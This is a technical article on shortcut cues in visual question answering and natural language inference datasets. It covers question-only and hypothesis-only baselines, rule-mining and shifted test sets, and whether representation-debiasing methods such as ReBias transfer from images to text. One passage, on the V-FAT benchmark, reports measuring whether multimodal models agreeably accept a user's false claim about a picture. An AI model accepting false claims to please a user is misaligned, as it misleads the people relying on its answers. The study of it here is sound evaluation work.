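# Shortcut biases in visual question answering and natural language inference datasets, and whether debiasing methods built for images work on them

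## Shortcuts, the two tasks, and what debiasing a representation means

Visual question answering (VQA) and natural language inference (NLI) are two standard tasks for testing machine learning models. In VQA, a model answers a question about a picture. In NLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. Researchers train models for both tasks on large datasets that crowd workers helped to write, and these datasets contain regularities that let a model guess many answers. The wording of a question often predicts its answer without the picture, and one word in the second sentence often predicts the label without the first. A model that learns these regularities can score well and still be unable to do the task.

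Researchers call these regularities shortcuts, dataset biases or annotation artifacts; "bias" here does not mean social prejudice. Debiasing methods try to produce models that do not rely on them. One group, representation debiasing, works on the internal features a model uses to compute its answer. Researchers developed much of it on images, where the typical shortcut is a background or a texture, and it may not work on questions and sentences.

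### The two tasks

Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, proposed the free-form version of the task and collected a dataset for it. They took 204,721 photographs from the MS COCO image collection and had crowd workers write three questions about each. They asked the workers for questions that any person looking at the scene could answer but a clever robot probably could not. Ten other workers then answered every question. A model's answer scores 1 if at least three of the ten gave exactly that answer, and otherwise one third for each worker who did.

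A model shown a photograph of ripe bananas and asked "What color is the banana?" is meant to answer "yellow" by using the photograph. A model that never receives the photograph can also answer "yellow", because that is the usual answer to the question. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) uses a picture of green bananas to illustrate how this goes wrong. Some answers can be predicted from just the opening words of the question. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that in the 2015 dataset, the answer to questions beginning "Is there a clock" is "yes" 98% of the time.

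In NLI, the first sentence is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. The label is *entailment* if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, *neutral* if it might be true, and *contradiction* if it is definitely not true. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, the best-known dataset, which has 570,152 sentence pairs. Workers saw the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph, and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

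One SNLI premise describes a woman who sells bamboo sticks and talks to two men on a loading dock. The hypothesis "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" is labelled a contradiction. A reader compares selling with not taking money, but a model can predict the label from the word "not", because the workers who wrote the hypotheses often made contradictions by negating something. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with about 34% for always guessing the most frequent label.

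These findings come from models of a decade ago, and results for newer models are mixed. In NLI, *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) tested RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, with uninformative premises. The model was 23.3 points more accurate on hypotheses with known giveaways than on those without, so it was still predicting labels from the hypothesis.

For VQA, *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven current models on 540 images. On the original questions, six open-weight models scored 40 to 69% with the image and only 5 to 9% without it, so they could rarely answer correctly from the text alone. All eleven models did much worse on new questions that one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had generated directly from the image. Gemini 2.5 Pro's own score fell from 74.3% to 35.9%. Singla and colleagues take this as a sign of reliance on text, but the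 new questions were also harder, and human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of the generated answers. Comparing these results with the older ones also requires care, because a model trained on one VQA dataset learns how often each answer occurs in it, while a general-purpose model tested without the image may never have learned those frequencies.

### Cue, signal and three kinds of test

The terms used below come from *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (Bahng, Chun and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a method called ReBias. Its example is a classifier for photographs of frogs. The animal's shape and skin pattern are *signal*, the features that make it a picture of a frog. Many frog photographs also show a swamp, which is a *shortcut cue* (the paper calls it the bias), a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but does not determine it in the intended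 task. The paper's test for telling the two apart is that changing the cue should not change the label, as when a frog is shown in a desert instead of a swamp.

The test works less well for language. Deleting "not" from the hypothesis about the bamboo sticks changes the label, because negation is part of what the sentence means. But "not" doesn't determine the label by itself, since the hypothesis with "not" would follow from a premise that described a woman giving her sticks away. In both language tasks, the cue is part of the information needed to answer correctly, whereas a swamp can be removed from a photograph without changing the frog. Mucsányi and colleagues list the question as the shortcut in VQA, and the question together with the image as the proper basis for an answer. For NLI, they list the set of words in the sentences as one shortcut and the whole sentence pair as the proper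 basis.

Whether a test reveals a shortcut depends on what changes between training and test data. Bahng and colleagues separate three cases:

| Test situation | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Nothing | Frogs in swamps and birds in the sky, in training and in test |
| Cross-domain | How often each value of the cue occurs | Training on frogs and birds in the wild, test on frogs and birds indoors |
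| Cross-bias | The link between cue and label | Training on frogs in swamps and birds in the sky, test on frogs in the sky and birds in swamps |

In their notation, *S* is the signal, *B* the cue and *Y* the label. In-distribution testing keeps the joint distribution *p*(*S*, *B*, *Y*) the same, as when a researcher randomly splits one dataset into training and test sets. Cross-domain testing changes *p*(*B*). In cross-bias testing, *B* and *Y* depend on each other in training, and *p*(*B*, *Y*) differs in the test while *p*(*B*) stays the same. Suppose half of all pictures show a swamp and half show sky, in both training and test. A model that uses only the background scores 100% in-distribution, 0% if the test swaps the backgrounds, and 50% if the test assigns them at random. *Cross-bias generalisation* means doing well on a cross-bias test after training on data where the cue predicts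 the label. A *shifted test* is a test set that removes or reverses that link.

Many surveys use a coarser division. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes only between test data with the training distribution and test data with any other distribution, and reports that the language model BERT-base loses more than 20% of its accuracy on the latter. But data from a new domain can preserve the link between a shortcut and the label, as it does in MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI. MultiNLI takes its premises from a range of written and spoken genres, and workers wrote the hypotheses by much the same procedure as for SNLI, as *Lost in Inference* (2024) describes. It has one test set from the domains of the training data and one from outside them. The hypothesis-only classifier of Gururangan and colleagues scored 53.9%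 on the first and 52.3% on the second, against about 35% for always choosing the most frequent label. The shortcut worked almost as well in the new domains, so a cross-domain test can fail to reveal it.

Training data also can't always show which feature a model should learn. If every frog in the data sits in a swamp and every bird is in the sky, the labels fit "frog against bird" and "swamp against sky" equally well. Mucsányi and colleagues call such a setting underspecified and argue that no method can solve it without further information, such as a few examples that break the pattern or some description of the cue. Without that information, a model tends to learn whichever feature is simpler. In their account, published methods that seem to need no extra information usually have some hidden in their assumptions. So the practical question about any debiasing method is what information about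 the cue it requires.

### What a representation is

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the one before. The numbers are called activations. In a typical classifier, the last list, *h*, goes into a final step that computes one score per label, *z* = *Wh* + *b*, where *W* is a table of learned weights and *b* is a list of constants. The label with the highest score is the prediction. The list *h* is the *representation*, and it contains everything the final step can use about the input. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of the field, describes the aim as learning representations from which a classifier can easily extract useful information.

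*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes the linear representation hypothesis, a common working assumption that each feature of the input corresponds to a direction in activation space. The representation is then a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. For example, "swamp" might be one direction in *h* and "frog-shaped" another.

A model can therefore give unbiased answers from a biased representation. If the weights in *W* cancel out along the swamp direction, the presence of a swamp has no effect on any score. But *h* still encodes the swamp, and a new final step trained on *h* could start using it again. To test whether *h* encodes a cue, researchers train a *probe*, a simple classifier, to predict the cue from *h*. The cue's *extractability* is how easily the probe can predict it.

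### Three families of remedy

**Rebalancing the data** changes the examples so that the cue no longer predicts the label. To do this for VQA, Goyal and colleagues showed workers 24 photographs similar to each question's original and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A question then has two pictures with different answers, so its wording alone doesn't determine which answer is correct. This only works when a suitable picture is available, and workers found none for 22% of the questions. Goyal and colleagues give "What color is the banana?" as an example.

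Deleting examples takes less work than collecting them, but it can create new cues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it becomes a cue for those labels. Rebalancing also addresses only the cues that somebody has recognised, as Du and colleagues note.

**Correcting predictions** leaves the data unchanged and adjusts how much the model learns from each example. This usually involves a *biased model*, built so that it can use only, or mostly, the shortcut cue. For VQA this can be a *question-only model*, which never sees the image, and for NLI a *hypothesis-only model*, which never sees the premise. During training, the biased model's output enters the loss of the *main model*, the one being debiased, so that examples the biased model gets right count for less. For example, in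 *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), the hypothesis-only model was most confident on contradictions, with "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as its top features, and the training method gave such examples less weight.

**Debiasing the representation** means requiring that *h* itself not contain the cue, or not depend on it. ReBias, for example, trains the main model so that its features are statistically independent of a biased model's features.

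Recent overviews often treat the last two families as one. Du and colleagues and *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), for example, divide remedies into those that change the data and those that change the model or its training. But the difference between the two families has measurable consequences. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) probed language models after debiasing on several datasets. The harder the training had pushed a model towards unbiased predictions, the more of the bias they could extract from its representation. A better score on a shifted test therefore does not show that the cue has been removed from the representation.

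The border is not perfectly sharp in practice. In their video experiments, Bahng and colleagues applied the independence condition to the scores *z* instead of to an earlier layer because this made training more stable.

### The question left open in 2020

Bahng and colleagues designed ReBias to avoid the requirements of earlier debiasing methods. Some of those methods needed a way to separate the cue from the signal in the input, some needed a way to collect or generate examples with unusual cues, and others needed a label for the cue on every example. These requirements are impractical for texture in photographs because nobody can list all textures. But it is easy to build a network that sees only small patches of an image and so can use little except texture. ReBias needs only such a biased model.

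They tested it on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds, photographs from nine broad ImageNet classes, and videos of human actions. In the same paper, they wrote that the idea was not exclusive to vision and named VQA and natural language understanding as an interesting direction for future research. For VQA, they suggested using models that see only the question as the biased models. For entailment, where models tend to rely on words that the two sentences share, they suggested *bag-of-words* classifiers, which treat a text as an unordered collection of words.

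Both suggestions relied on existing techniques. RUBi and LearnedMixin, which Bahng and colleagues used for comparison, already worked with biased models of this sort, but at the level of predictions. RUBi was originally a VQA method. The untested step was to make a representation independent of such a model.

That step may be useful for language, though there are also reasons to expect trouble. A biased model adds little for a single word such as "not", which is easy to label. But Gururangan and colleagues found that even the most telling words are not very frequent and that workers had many different habits of phrasing, so listing every cue is about as impractical as listing every texture. A biased model can pick up many of these cues at once.

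According to Bahng and colleagues, a biased model should ideally capture the cue and none of the signal beyond it, though they accept that real ones fall short. A question-only model falls far short, because it separates questions about colour from questions about number, a distinction the main model also needs. A bag-of-words classifier for NLI has the same defect. It can learn that "dog" in the premise and "animal" in the hypothesis go with entailment, which is a correct inference as well as a habit of the crowd workers. A hypothesis-only model would avoid that particular overlap with the signal, but it does not receive the premise, so it cannot represent the words the two sentences share, which was the cue Bahng and colleagues had in mind.

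## How to find shortcut cues in visual question answering data

To remove a shortcut cue from a VQA model, researchers must first find out which cues the training data contains. The usual procedure has four steps: train a question-only model, count the answers to each question opening, train a model on the images alone, and search for combinations of question words and objects that predict an answer. Researchers have mostly applied it to VQA v1, the 2015 dataset of Agrawal and colleagues, and VQA v2, the version that Goyal and colleagues balanced by adding a second picture to most questions. Multimodal language models need further checks because they usually answer a benchmark's questions without having trained on it.

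### Compare a question-only model with the full model

A question-only model is the model under study with its image input disconnected, trained on the same questions and answers. Its score on held-out questions means little without the scores of the full model and of a model that always gives the same answer. Goyal and colleagues report all three. The figures here are accuracies in percent, and each model was trained and tested on the same dataset.

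| Model | VQA v1 | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 27.4 | 24.0 |
| Question-only network | 48.2 | 43.0 |
| Similar network with the image | 54.4 | 51.6 |
| MCB, winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge | 60.4 | 59.1 |

On VQA v1, the question-only network scored 21 points higher than always answering "yes", and adding the image gained only 6.2 more points.

Not all of those 21 points come from shortcuts. Yes/no questions have two plausible answers, so a model given only the questions would get about half of them right even in perfectly balanced data. Recognising that a question asks for a colour or a number is also part of the task. Finding the cues themselves requires looking at the answers within each type of question.

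### Count the answers to each question opening

In VQA v1, "tennis" is the right answer to 41% of questions that start with "What sport is", and "2" is right for 39% of those that start with "How many". For "Is the man standing", the answer is "no" 69% of the time. A model that answers "yes" to every question starting with "Do you see a" is right 87% of the time without reading the rest of the question. Goyal and colleagues attribute part of this to workers seeing the picture while they wrote the questions, so they asked about a clock tower when they could see one.

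Always answering "yes" scores 27.4% on VQA v1 because "yes" is the most common answer overall. Choosing the most common answer for each question's opening words scores much higher. Suppose a test has 100 questions each beginning with "What sport is", "How many" and "Do you see a". Always answering "yes" earns 87 points out of 300, or 29%, all from the "Do you see a" questions. Answering "tennis", "2" and "yes" respectively earns 41 + 39 + 87 = 167 points, or 56%.

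Goyal and colleagues argue for evening out *P*(*A*|*Q*), the probability of each answer given the question. If every answer were only made equally common across the whole dataset, a question's opening words could still predict its answer.

### Why a second picture did not remove the priors

A question-only model gives the same answer to both pictures in a VQA v2 pair, so it gets at least one wrong. This limits its score on paired questions to roughly 50%, which is still about twice what always answering "yes" would score. A model can get close to that limit by learning which answers are common.

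The pairing was also incomplete. Some questions never got a second picture, and for about 9% of the questions, the ten people who answered for the new picture mostly gave the old answer again.

Even a successful pair only guarantees a different answer, which may also be a common one. After balancing, "baseball" was slightly more common than "tennis" for sport questions, and the two together still led the other sports, though by less than before. Goyal and colleagues measured the overall change with entropy, which is zero when one answer is always right and grows as the answers spread more evenly. Averaged over question types, entropy rose by 56%.

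The remaining priors also help a model on the test set. In their survey *Robust Visual Question Answering*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out that VQA v2 takes its training and test splits from those of the MS COCO image collection. These splits probably have similar distributions, so an answer common in training is likely to be common in the test set too.

Balancing the data did affect training. Goyal and colleagues took models trained on VQA v1, tested them on the balanced data, and then retrained them on a balanced training set of about the same size. MCB improved from 54.2% to 56.1%, while the question-only model improved by less than 0.1 points. Since only the models with access to the image improved noticeably, the balanced data seems to have taught them to use the image more.

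### Train a model on the images alone

An image-only model has to answer without seeing the question. Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) trained one on VQA v2 in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*. It scored 23.7%, slightly less than always answering "yes" would score, while their question-only model scored 44.1%.

Multiple-choice benchmarks need a slightly different test. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark, removes the question but keeps the image and the answer options, because language models can often find the right option from the list alone.

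Images can contain cues even when an image-only model scores low. A racket in a picture hardly predicts the answer unless the question is about a sport. Neither a question-only nor an image-only model can use such a combination of question and image cues, so finding it takes a different method.

### Mine rules that combine words and objects

Dancette and colleagues searched the VQA v2 training set for simple rules of the form "if these words are in the question and these objects are in the picture, give this answer". They proceeded as follows:

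1. Run an object detector on every picture and list the names of the objects it finds.
2. Turn each example into a checklist that records which of about 13,000 words, 1,600 object names and 3,000 answers are present.
3. Find all sets of words, objects and an answer that occur together often enough. The threshold was about eight examples.
4. Turn each set into a rule that predicts the answer from the rest of the set. Keep the rule if it is right for at least 30% of the training examples it matches.
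5. If two rules have the same conditions, keep the more accurate one. Drop a rule with extra conditions if a shorter rule predicts the same answer more accurately.

The search produced about 1.12 million rules, and about 90% of them combine words and objects. Some examples:

| Words in the question | Object in the picture | Answer | Right in training | Right in validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| what, color, is, snow | (none needed) | white | 90.6% of 95 | 95.7% of 92 |
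| what, sport | racket | tennis | 98.1% of 667 | 99.0% of 291 |
| what, sport, this | skateboard | skateboarding | 98.2% of 53 | 87.1% of 31 |
| what, they, playing | controller | wii | 100% of 30 | 88.9% of 9 |

The rules ignore word order and the position of objects, so they fail on some questions. One question contains all the words of the snow rule but asks about the colour of a snow suit, which is pink. Another asks which sport people are playing on the field in the background. The answer is soccer, although there is a racket in the picture.

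Dancette and colleagues created a test protocol called VQA-CE, for "counterexamples", by dividing the VQA v2 validation set. A question is *easy* if at least one matching rule gives the right answer, and a *counterexample* if every matching rule gives a wrong one. The split has 147,681 easy questions and 63,298 counterexamples.

| Model | All questions | Easy | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
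| Image only | 23.7 | 33.6 | 1.6 |
| Question only | 44.1 | 58.6 | 11.6 |
| UpDown, which works from detected objects | 63.5 | 76.7 | 33.9 |
| ViLBERT, pretrained on images with captions | 67.8 | 80.5 | 39.2 |

UpDown and ViLBERT score almost 30 points lower on the counterexamples than on the whole set. Shortcuts probably explain only part of this gap, because common answers such as "yes" and "no" are less frequent among the counterexamples, and rare answers can be difficult even for a model that uses the image properly.

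Individual rules give more direct evidence. The skateboard rule matches 31 validation questions and is wrong for four of them. UpDown and ViLBERT answered "skateboarding" to all 31, while the question-only model mostly answered "baseball". Dancette and colleagues selected the rules that agreed best with the models, so a few perfect matches could be luck. But both models also followed a "surfing" rule from the same list on all 55 questions it matches, including about seven where it is wrong.

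### Test a fixed list of cues

In *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, Si, Meng and colleagues (2022) started from a list of nine cues instead of searching for rules. They were responding to VQA-CP, an older benchmark that changes only the distribution of answers for each question type between training and testing, so it can't reveal reliance on other cues. To build their own benchmark, VQA-VS, they merged the training and validation data of VQA v2 and randomly split it again into 70% training, 5% validation and 25% test data.

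Each question gets a label for each cue. The question type comes from a list of 65 openings. The keyword is the word in the rest of the question with the strongest statistical link to the right answer, which Si and colleagues measure as

MI(*w*, *a*) = log [ *f*(*w*, *a*) / ( *f*(*w*) · *f*(*a*) / *K* ) ].

Here *f*(*w*), *f*(*a*) and *f*(*w*, *a*) count the examples that contain the word, the answer and both, and *K* is the total number of examples. The denominator is how often the word and the answer would occur together if they were unrelated. The key object is chosen from the picture in a similar way.

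For each cue, Si and colleagues then grouped the test questions by label. They kept the groups with an uneven spread of answers and collected the questions with rare answers from them, a procedure they took from the GQA-OOD test set. This gives nine shifted tests, and a model that relies on a cue should do badly on that cue's test.

The examples in this table are all labels for one question, which asks what the wall behind a bed is made of. The last two columns show how many percentage points two models lose compared with their scores on the ordinary test, which are 65.2% for UpDown and 72.2% for LXMERT, a pretrained model.

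| Cue | Labels of the example | UpDown loses | LXMERT loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question type | "what type of" | 32.8 | 35.8 |
| Keyword | "material" | 20.1 | 20.3 |
| Keyword pair | "material", "wall" | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Question type + keyword | "what type of", "material" | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Key object | chair | 31.8 | 34.5 |
| Key object pair | chair, bed | 23.9 | 25.8 |
| Question type + key object | "what type of", chair | 18.8 | 18.7 |
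| Keyword + key object | "material", chair | 10.9 | 9.8 |
| Question type + keyword + key object | "what type of", "material", chair | 8.3 | 4.8 |

A model that used the cue in the last row might name the usual material of chairs, although the question is about the wall.

Some of the large loss for key objects probably comes from the question type, so the loss is weaker evidence of a purely visual shortcut than its size suggests. About half of the questions in the key-object test also appear in the question-type test. Objects and question types also tend to occur together in the data. For example, pictures of people come with questions that start with "Who is".

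Si and colleagues also linked these losses to the training data by varying the share of training examples with common answers while keeping the total fixed. For all nine cues, UpDown became less accurate on rare answers as that share rose. Its accuracy on common answers levelled off once those examples made up about 30% of the training data, so the model needed few of them to learn the pattern.

### Separate dataset cues from pretraining expectations

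UpDown and the question-only models learned their cues from a training split. A multimodal language model that was never trained on that split may still be biased toward answering "yellow" when asked the color of a banana, because of the text it was pretrained on. Rebalancing a VQA dataset weakens the dataset's own cues but may leave biases from pretraining intact.

Zhou, Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *TopoPerception*, draw a related distinction between statistical and semantic shortcuts. Statistical shortcuts are patterns across many examples, and a model normally needs training to pick them up. A semantic shortcut is visible in a single example, such as a question that can be answered from its text alone. Many current benchmarks have no training split, so Zhou and colleagues consider these benchmarks exposed mainly to semantic shortcuts.

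Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, argue that designers should check whether models can answer questions from general knowledge or from patterns in the benchmark itself. For example, a model can answer "How tall is the refrigerator?" from general knowledge. In VSI-Bench, a benchmark of spatial reasoning, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". Among the CV-Bench questions about which object is closer to the camera, books are the correct answer in 60 of the 64 that involve them, while a bookcase is the correct answer in none of the 42 that involve one.

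The usual *blind test* runs a trained model without the image. It measures how well the model can already answer from the text alone, but it can miss patterns that the model would learn from similar data. Brown and colleagues propose splitting the test set into five parts, training a text-only language model on the questions, options and correct answers of four parts, and testing it on the fifth. They repeat this until every part has been tested. Subtracting the same model's score before this training shows how much it improved by learning patterns in the benchmark.

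They did this with Qwen2-7B. The scores are mostly the average probability, in percent, that the model gives to the correct option.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar, selected to require the image | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

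VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, whose questions are generated from templates, contain the most learnable patterns. On MMMU, which tests expert knowledge, GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image. Yet training on the test set taught Qwen2-7B almost nothing, so GPT-4o probably relied on knowledge it already had. This result depends somewhat on the measure, because Qwen2-7B did gain 5.4 points when Brown and colleagues counted correct answers instead of probabilities.

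Training data from the same generator as a test can contain the same patterns, even if it includes none of the test answers. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 new questions made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score on the benchmark rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so the model could have made most of this gain without learning anything about vision.

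They then used hand-written filters to remove the most predictable questions from VSI-Bench, which made up 54% of the benchmark. The trained model's score fell from 44.7% to 32.0% without the video, and from 57.1% to 48.7% with it. The gap between the two scores grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4.

### Test expectations against unusual pictures

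A blind test shows that a model can answer without the picture, which doesn't mean that it ignores the picture when it has one. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *V-FAT*, tested this by making the picture contradict what a model would expect. They started from about 800 pictures that break with common sense and expanded them into 4,026 test items, half multiple-choice and half open-ended. They tested 12 multimodal models at three levels:

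- **Level 1** combines an unusual picture, for example one with odd colours, with a neutral question.
- **Level 2** combines an ordinary picture with a prompt that makes a false claim about it.
- **Level 3** combines an unusual picture with a prompt that claims the usual thing is there.

Wang and colleagues report accuracy and the Visual Robustness Score, which is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of answers that avoid the expected but wrong answer. A model that is right 60% of the time scores 0.60 if all its mistakes are the expected wrong answer, and 0.75 if none of them are. Unlike accuracy alone, the score separates reliance on expectations from poor vision.

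Levels 1 and 3 both use unusual pictures, so comparing them shows the effect of adding the misleading prompt. On open-ended questions, all 12 models were 3 to 13 points less accurate at level 3. The effect was weaker on multiple-choice questions, where ten models lost accuracy, seven of them by less than six points, and Gemini-3-Flash improved from 92.1% to 95.4%.

Level 2 instead measures whether a model is so agreeable that it accepts a user's false claim about an ordinary picture. A model can do this without having any wrong expectation about the picture.

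### Check whether the text gives the answer away

Several benchmark papers published in 2026 also test models on older benchmarks without the images. *MMGist* (2026) reports an average text-only accuracy of 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU. *DatBench* (2026) ran 27 models without images and found that over 70% of the questions in its "General" category could be answered from the text alone.

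One of its examples, from AI2D, is a question about how many stages a mosquito's development has, and the answer is the same whatever the diagram looks like. A model that answers from the text is therefore using signal rather than a shortcut, and the flaw is in the benchmark, which is meant to test vision. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark, found similar cases among 60 questions that GPT-5-Mini had answered correctly without the image. In some, the text already contained most of the conditions needed to answer. In others, the model could eliminate the wrong options, which is closer to a shortcut.

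Some studies count a question as solvable if any of several attempts succeeds. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that 2,190 of 4,751 questions (46%) were answered correctly without the image by at least one of five models. In *Watch Before You Answer* (2026), a single model answered each question in a training set ten times, and at least one answer was correct for 33.4% of the image questions and 74.5% of the video questions.

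These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often guessing would succeed. On a question with four options, five random guesses include the right answer 76% of the time, and ten guesses 94%. Open-ended questions are much harder to guess. In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) account for guessing with a *shortcut gap*, which is text-only accuracy minus the accuracy of random guessing. Blind tests can also miss shortcuts when a model declines to answer. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, GPT-5.5 returned an empty response to 79% of the questions it was given without an image.

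The clearest text cue comes from benchmarks that test whether a model can recognise an unanswerable question. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) gave the multimodal model Qwen2.5-VL-7B either the text alone, including any answer options, or the image alone. They then trained a probe on the model's activations to predict whether the item was answerable. The table shows the probe's AUROC, the probability that it correctly ranks a random answerable item against a random unanswerable one. Guessing gives 50%. The descriptions of the MM-UPD items follow *Dr. No* (2026).

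| Benchmark | What makes items unanswerable | Text only | Image only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-UPD, absent answer | The correct option is missing | 100.0 | 49.8 |
| MM-UPD, incompatible options | The options do not fit the question | 99.8 | 50.0 |
| MM-UPD, incompatible question | The question does not fit the image | 50.0 | 84.0 |
| TUBench, tables | Cells in the pictured table are blank | 50.0 | 100.0 |
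| UNK-VQA | Changes to the question or the image | 50.9 | 53.2 |

In the first four rows, the cue is in whatever part of the item the designers changed. He and Chen attribute the perfect separation on the absent-answer items to the removal of options, which leaves a trace in the text. A probe can learn to detect that trace without working out the correct answer. A model trained on such items would learn the same cue, so it matters most when developers use the benchmark as training data.

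UNK-VQA has no comparable cue. *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (2026) explains that the dataset's designers altered questions and images from VQA v2, then had people judge whether each result was answerable. Altered items can fall into either class, which is probably why traces of the changes don't reveal the label. The text-only probe's accuracy on UNK-VQA was 54.0%, no better than always predicting "unanswerable", which is the correct label for 54.3% of the items.

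He and Chen filtered such cues out of their own benchmark. They generated 30,386 questions and kept about a quarter, choosing those whose answerability was hardest to predict with a text-only probe. After further checks, 1,852 remained. New text-only probes scored 48.2% on the test questions, where guessing gives 50%. These probes used the same language model as the filter, so a probe using a different model might still detect a cue.

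Zhou and colleagues avoided text cues in TopoPerception by using the same question and the same five options for every image, so the text cannot predict which answer is right. This works for their narrow task of recognising how shapes in synthetic images connect, but an open-ended VQA dataset needs different questions for different images.

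## How to find shortcut cues in natural language inference data

Most shortcut cues in NLI data come from the habits of the people who wrote the hypotheses. Researchers usually start by training a hypothesis-only model to measure how well labels can be predicted without the premise. They then use word statistics to find the cues that make this possible, and edit individual examples to test whether a trained model relies on them.

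### How crowd workers create the cues

Gururangan and colleagues suggest that SNLI's workers found quick ways to write the three hypotheses for each caption. They could replace "dog" with "animal" to write an entailment, add a reason for the action to write a neutral hypothesis, and add a negation to write a contradiction.

Workers may have learned some of these tricks from the instructions. For the example premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed hypothesis, which replaces the dogs and the field with more general words and leaves out the number. The neutral hypothesis, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", adds a purpose. All of these changes are common in the finished dataset.

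The captions also affected what workers wrote. Most captions describe an activity, so a worker could contradict almost any of them by writing that the people were asleep. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) lists ten words that strongly predict contradiction in SNLI, including "sleeping", "asleep" and "sleeps". "Cat" is also on the list, probably because many of the photographs show dogs.

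SNLI's labels often treat the caption as a complete description of the scene. For example, they may treat a caption about a dog in a field as ruling out a cat, even though both could be there. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, calls this a local closed-world assumption, under which any important object or action that the caption leaves out counts as absent.

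None of these habits makes an individual label wrong. The problem is that each kind of sentence occurs too often with one label.

### Train a model on the hypotheses alone

Gururangan and colleagues built their hypothesis-only model with fastText, a classifier that counts words and pairs of neighbouring words. Poliak and colleagues used InferSent, a neural network that reads the words in order. The table compares the two models' accuracies, in percent, with the accuracy of always choosing the most frequent label and that of the best published models of the time, which received both sentences.

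| Dataset | Most frequent label | fastText, hypothesis only | InferSent, hypothesis only | Best model with both sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 | 89.3 |
| MultiNLI, same domains as training | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 | 80.6 |
| MultiNLI, new domains | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 | 83.2 |

The InferSent scores for MultiNLI come from the development sets and the other model scores come from test sets, so small differences between them mean little. But InferSent never scores more than three points above fastText, which suggests that most of what the hypotheses reveal about the label is in single words and word pairs.

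Román Jaimes repeated the experiment on SNLI with ELECTRA-Small, a small pretrained language model. It scored 61.6% on hypotheses alone and 89.4% with both sentences. The hypothesis-only score measures how accurate a model can be using only the cues. It doesn't show whether a model given both sentences uses them, because that model could answer the same examples correctly by comparing the sentences. His conclusion that any accuracy between 33.3% and 61.6% probably reflects shortcuts therefore doesn't follow.

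Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets, and the hypothesis-only model clearly beat always guessing the most frequent label on six. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the only two whose hypotheses crowd workers had written from scratch. In five other datasets, people had only labelled pairs that someone else or a program had put together. On three of these, the model predicted the most frequent label every time.

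A hypothesis-only model can also score highly by using knowledge about the world. On SPR, a dataset generated from annotations for another task, the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, compared with the best published result of 80.6%. Many SPR hypotheses state that something was sentient. The model correctly accepted this for "experts" and rejected it for "the campaign", which requires knowing only what the words mean.

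A low score does not rule out shortcuts either. On SICK, the hypothesis-only model scored 56.9%, the same as always guessing the most frequent label. But Gururangan and colleagues cite Lai and Hockenmaier, who found that negation and words shared between the premise and hypothesis predict SICK's labels well. A hypothesis-only model misses the shared words because it isn't given the premise.

The full model's score matters for the same reason as in VQA. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a dataset collected in three rounds by asking writers to fool a model. Hypothesis-only models do much worse on it than on SNLI, but so do full models. In the second round, RoBERTa scored 43.3% with both sentences and 42.6% with the hypothesis alone. The paper attributes the similar scores to the difficulty of the test, since the same model, trained on the same data, scored about 86% on MultiNLI.

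Besides "annotation artifacts", papers call the problem "statistical irregularities", "partial-input heuristics" or, as in *HypoNLI* (2020), "hypothesis-only bias".

### List the cues by label

The following words come from the lists of Gururangan and colleagues and of Román Jaimes, who also gives the examples.

| Label | Typical words | What the writer did | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors, some, at least | Replaced something specific with something general | "A dog runs in a field" → "An animal is outside" |
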